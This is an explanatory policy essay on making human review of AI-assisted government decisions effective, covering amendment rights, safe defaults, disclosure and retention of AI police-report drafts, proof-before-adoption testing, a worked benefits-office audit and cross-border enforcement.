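Even a thoughtful reviewer has little power over a draft they can only accept or reject. The right to amend gives them more, provided that changing a draft takes no more work than approving it. The reversion point, meaning what happens if the reviewer doesn't approve the draft, matters as much. Oregon's voters gained power over school budgets once a no vote could no longer close the schools, and the same principle can protect people who depend on the state. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. If the official is unsure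 or late, the family keeps its income. As a result, the state pays some people who turn out to be ineligible. The rule doesn't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue.

Competing drafts from independent AI systems are a less certain remedy. Models from different companies often err in the same direction, so three that agree can look like a majority. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore measured the pressure to conform as well as accuracy when several AIs advised one person. Opposed drafts, one for granting a claim and one for refusing it, look more promising. But they double what the official has to read, and nobody seems to have tested them on working officials.

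### Disclosure, and keeping the first draft

Disclosure lets other people check the human's work, though it doesn't make anyone read more carefully. In 2025, when an officer closed the window in Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports, the AI's first version disappeared, so nobody could later tell which words were the officer's. The digital rights group EFF quotes an Axon manager saying that this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that the tool had drafted. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from four months because its reports carried a disclosure that staff could search for.

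In October 2025 California became the first US state to require police to disclose on every page of a report that AI was used to write it, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law, SB 524, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, according to a summary by ETO, which tracks AI legislation. The saved draft is more useful than the disclosure because it shows what the officer changed. Defence lawyers can compare the draft with the final report in a single case, and auditors can do the same across thousands. An unchanged draft may have been accurate, so it is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the officer failed to check it.

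### Practice without AI

The obvious way for officials to keep their skills is to work regularly without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. In a simulator study published the following year by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots could still handle the controls well but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. If officials are similar, they need to practise deciding whole cases, because filling in forms by hand once a month will do little for them.

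Deciding cases without AI could harm real claimants if those decisions were worse. An office can avoid this by using closed cases, or by having the AI check the decision after the official has made it.

### Proof before adoption

In Britain, 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its output, and 67% say they check it significantly, according to survey figures in ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Those figures don't show whether the checks catch anything. Ben Green would make public agencies find out before they adopt a system. His proposal, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), works like this for high-stakes uses:

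1. The agency justifies using an algorithm for the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, may be unacceptable however accurate the system is.
2. Developers run quick laboratory experiments with ordinary people to see how the oversight breaks down.
3. They repeat the experiments with the staff who would do the job. The agency goes ahead only if the system improves their decisions and they can do the oversight it plans.
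4. The agency publishes the evidence, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval for surveillance technology.
5. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring its staff, for instance by checking whether they override the system more often for one racial group.

None of the 41 policies Green reviewed required such experiments. His plan puts the burden on the people who choose the system instead of the clerk who uses it. It would have exposed the weakness of the Polish reviews before anyone lost access to training.

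Accuracy scores don't measure how much human review an AI system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An agency that chose a system on accuracy alone could hire a third more reviewers than it needed.

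The main weakness of these tests is that their results go out of date. Staff may be more careful in an experiment than in their third year on the job, and a supplier may replace the model a month after the council votes. Small agencies would also struggle to pay for the tests. They could share results, but only if they used the same software in much the same way.

### A benefits office

Suppose 12 reviewers decide housing benefit claims with an AI's help. Each gets 500 files a month, or 25 a day, which leaves about 17 minutes per file in a seven-hour day. The reviewer reads the file and records a provisional answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. The reviewer then makes a final decision and writes a sentence explaining it. Existing payments continue until the final decision.

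Fifteen of each reviewer's 500 files are closed cases in which the office already knows the right answer. In about half of them, the office has replaced the AI's recommendation with a wrong one. The rest have a correct recommendation, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. An auditor could check most of this without interviewing anyone:

| Measure | What the records show | What they don't show |
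|---|---|---|
| Judgment before advice | How often reviewers switch to the AI's answer | Whether the first answer was a guess |
| Planted files | Wrong advice caught, and right advice rejected | Mistakes of a kind nobody planted |
| Caseload limit | Files per day and minutes per file | Whether anyone was reading |
| Written reasons | The same sentence pasted into many files | Whether a chatbot wrote it |
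| Right to amend | Changes between first draft and final letter | Whether an unchanged draft was right |
| Safe default | Payments that continued during a delay | Hardship among new applicants |
| Practice without AI | Error rates on unassisted cases over time | Skills those cases don't require |

Reviewing the planted files would take about 50 hours a month, roughly a third of one reviewer's time. With 180 tests a month, the office would soon learn how the team as a whole was doing. If reviewers resemble airport screeners, the office would need nearly seven months to rank individuals roughly and over a year to discipline anyone fairly.

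The team might catch 36 of 90 wrong recommendations and reject 4 of 90 correct ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of real cases, the reviewers would then correct 40 errors and introduce 40 new ones in every 1,000 claims. The override rate alone would not show this, and the office would have to decide whether to train the reviewers, show them only doubtful cases or stop.

### Decisions made somewhere else

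These measures don't cover cases that leave the office or the country. One response is to refuse to recognise decisions that no human made. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have a similar domestic policy. In a memo quoted by EFF, they said that for now they will not accept police narratives produced with AI's help. This puts pressure on the police, who need prosecutors to bring their cases. But without a saved draft, prosecutors depend on officers to admit using AI.

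Countries already refuse to enforce some foreign judgments. A 2010 law bars American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that makes most arbitration awards enforceable abroad, lets a court reject an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. A legislature could declare that awards made without a human conflict with public policy. Courts read the public policy exception narrowly, though, and it is unsettled whether they would apply it to a machine's award without such a law.

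Refusing to enforce an AI arbitrator's award helps only when the winner needs the refusing country's courts. A company can still collect from a customer's assets elsewhere, and a platform that has already frozen a seller's account doesn't need a court. Refusal can also hurt the wrong person, such as a small supplier who agreed to a cheap AI arbitrator and won fairly. A narrower rule would protect only consumers and employees who did not agree to AI arbitration after the dispute began.

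Agreements between jurisdictions can remove the reward for dropping a requirement. The best model may be the 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies that more than 130 countries backed in 2021. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so it gains little by undercutting them. States could similarly agree that an insurer's denial has no effect in any of them unless a doctor reviewed it, wherever the insurer is based. But the United States later won an exemption from much of the tax plan for its own companies, and an agreement on human review would be harder to police because inspectors would need logs like the benefits office's, whereas a tax authority can count money.

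### When the AI is better than its reviewers

Most of these designs encourage officials to disagree with the machine, which does more harm as the machine improves and leaves fewer errors to correct. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think first, could make matters worse. At the rates in Buçinca's experiment, with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, it would rescue about 4 more decisions per 1,000 and spoil about 49 more. The second figure depends on the five-point loss that the experiment could not confirm, though a loss is what one would expect. The participants were also volunteers looking at pictures of meals, so the rates may not hold for benefits officers.

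*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight by its goal of sufficiently reducing risk, including risks from people as well as from the AI. By that standard, a conscientious reviewer who makes decisions worse is not providing effective oversight. Requiring a second person to confirm each override would stop some bad ones, but it would again make disagreeing with the AI harder than agreeing with it.

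Supporters of a human decision can accept its errors in exchange for something else, such as a hearing or a jury of equals. That position is reasonable if they say how many errors they would accept. It is hard to defend for routine claims, where the applicant mostly wants the right amount of money on time.

The alternative is to reserve fewer decisions for humans and protect those properly. Green sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests, he would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, he would keep humans in charge even if the algorithm is good.

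British law now permits a similar choice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says organisations may either involve a human consistently or automate the decision and provide safeguards, but they can't automate it while claiming consistent human involvement. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* explains that, under the regulator's draft guidance, a human must consider every decision before it takes effect, and occasional spot checks don't count.

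For the benefits office, the law might reserve to humans the choice of aims, rules and people in charge. Legislators would set the income limit and decide how many wrongful payments they would tolerate to avoid one wrongful refusal. A minister could suspend the system, and voters could remove the minister. The AI would settle ordinary claims. The 12 reviewers now spend 17 minutes on each of 6,000 files. In a quarter of those hours, they could spend two hours on each of 210 contested cases. Humans would also decide matters like the targets built into the Polish formula, which counsellors could not change.

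This is the better arrangement for most high-volume decisions, but ministers who no longer have staff handling cases will learn how the rules work from reports, and AI may write both those reports and the options for reform. The reserved decisions therefore need the strongest of the protections above, including opposed drafts, time to amend them and an acceptable default, and there are few enough of these decisions to make this practical.

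Human control of three or four decisions at the top also cannot replace every human further down. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, but that safeguard depends on having many people in the army and the police. A defendant facing prison has a claim to human judgment that a well-chosen sentencing policy does not meet. Even the benefits office must keep enough trained people to run without the AI for a while, because a minister cannot really suspend the AI if the only alternative is to stop everyone's payments.
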